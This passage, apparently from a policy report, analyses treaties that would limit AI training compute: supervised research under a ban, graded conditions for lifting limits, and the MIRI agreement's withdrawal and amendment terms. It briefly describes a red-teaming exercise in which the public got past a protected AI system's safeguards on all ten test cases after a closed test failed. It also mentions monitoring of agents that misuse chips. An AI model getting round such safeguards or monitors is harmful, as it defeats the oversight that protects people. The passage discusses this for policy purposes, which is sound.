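One reply is that a complete ban would prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. Scher and colleagues themselves suggest that, before lifting the ban, states should wait for a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers cannot build that record without experiments. States could also offset the efficiency gains from supervised research by lowering the treaty's compute limits. A programme that moved at a tenth of the historical pace would improve efficiency by about 12 percent a year, so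 the limits would have to fall by about a tenth each year.

The reply holds only while progress is gradual. The saving from the transformer alone would equal 18 years of progress at the supervised rate. A treaty body should therefore prefer experiments that would be useful even if they produced no new capability, such as tests of whether a monitoring system catches agents that misuse chips. An AI-led search for better general training methods is the hardest to justify, because the more it succeeds, the more it weakens the treaty.

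### When restrictions end

Finke looked at eight treaties or groups of treaties, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found that none sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early. He then graded seven ways of deciding when to relax a limit on AI training. His criteria included accuracy, meaning how well the condition tracks a real fall in risk, and sovereignty, meaning how much freedom states keep.

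| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
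| Conditions that states set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only option with high accuracy, but it is difficult to turn into a test. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the closed test would have relaxed its limits too early.

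An absence of incidents is easier to check, but Finke points out that anyone who wanted to keep the restrictions could deliberately cause an incident. The grade of "medium" for accuracy also seems too high, since the safe use of today's models is little evidence that stronger ones would be safe.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. A new organisation would use that time to work out conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If states could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond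 if an outsider started to catch up.

A five-year limit could release a lot of progress at once when it expired. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run at the end of the five years would achieve as much as one with 243 times the compute at the start. Finke therefore envisages raising the compute limit in stages, similar to the evolving limits OpenAI has proposed. A government that wanted the agreement to end could still refuse every proposed condition until the five years were up.

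MIRI's agreement has no end date, so its restrictions stay in place by default. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. After it leaves, the agreement still allows the other members to sabotage or attack its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These terms would deter a state from leaving to start a race, but they might also deter it from joining.

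Under the MIRI agreement, the members hold a review conference every three years, but only the executive council, initially the United States and China, can amend the text. An amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees. Other members can suggest changes but, unlike members of the Montreal Protocol, cannot vote on them.

The technical body's director-general can act faster in an emergency. If researchers discovered a method that cut the computing needed for training to a tenth, the director-general could lower the limit from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³ the same day. If either Washington or Beijing objected, the old limit would return after 30 days, even though the new method would still exist. It would be safer to keep an emergency limit in force until both governments agreed to lift it, with an exception for medical projects that were already approved. That would give the director-general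 a great deal of power, but the two governments appoint the director-general and can dismiss them by agreement.
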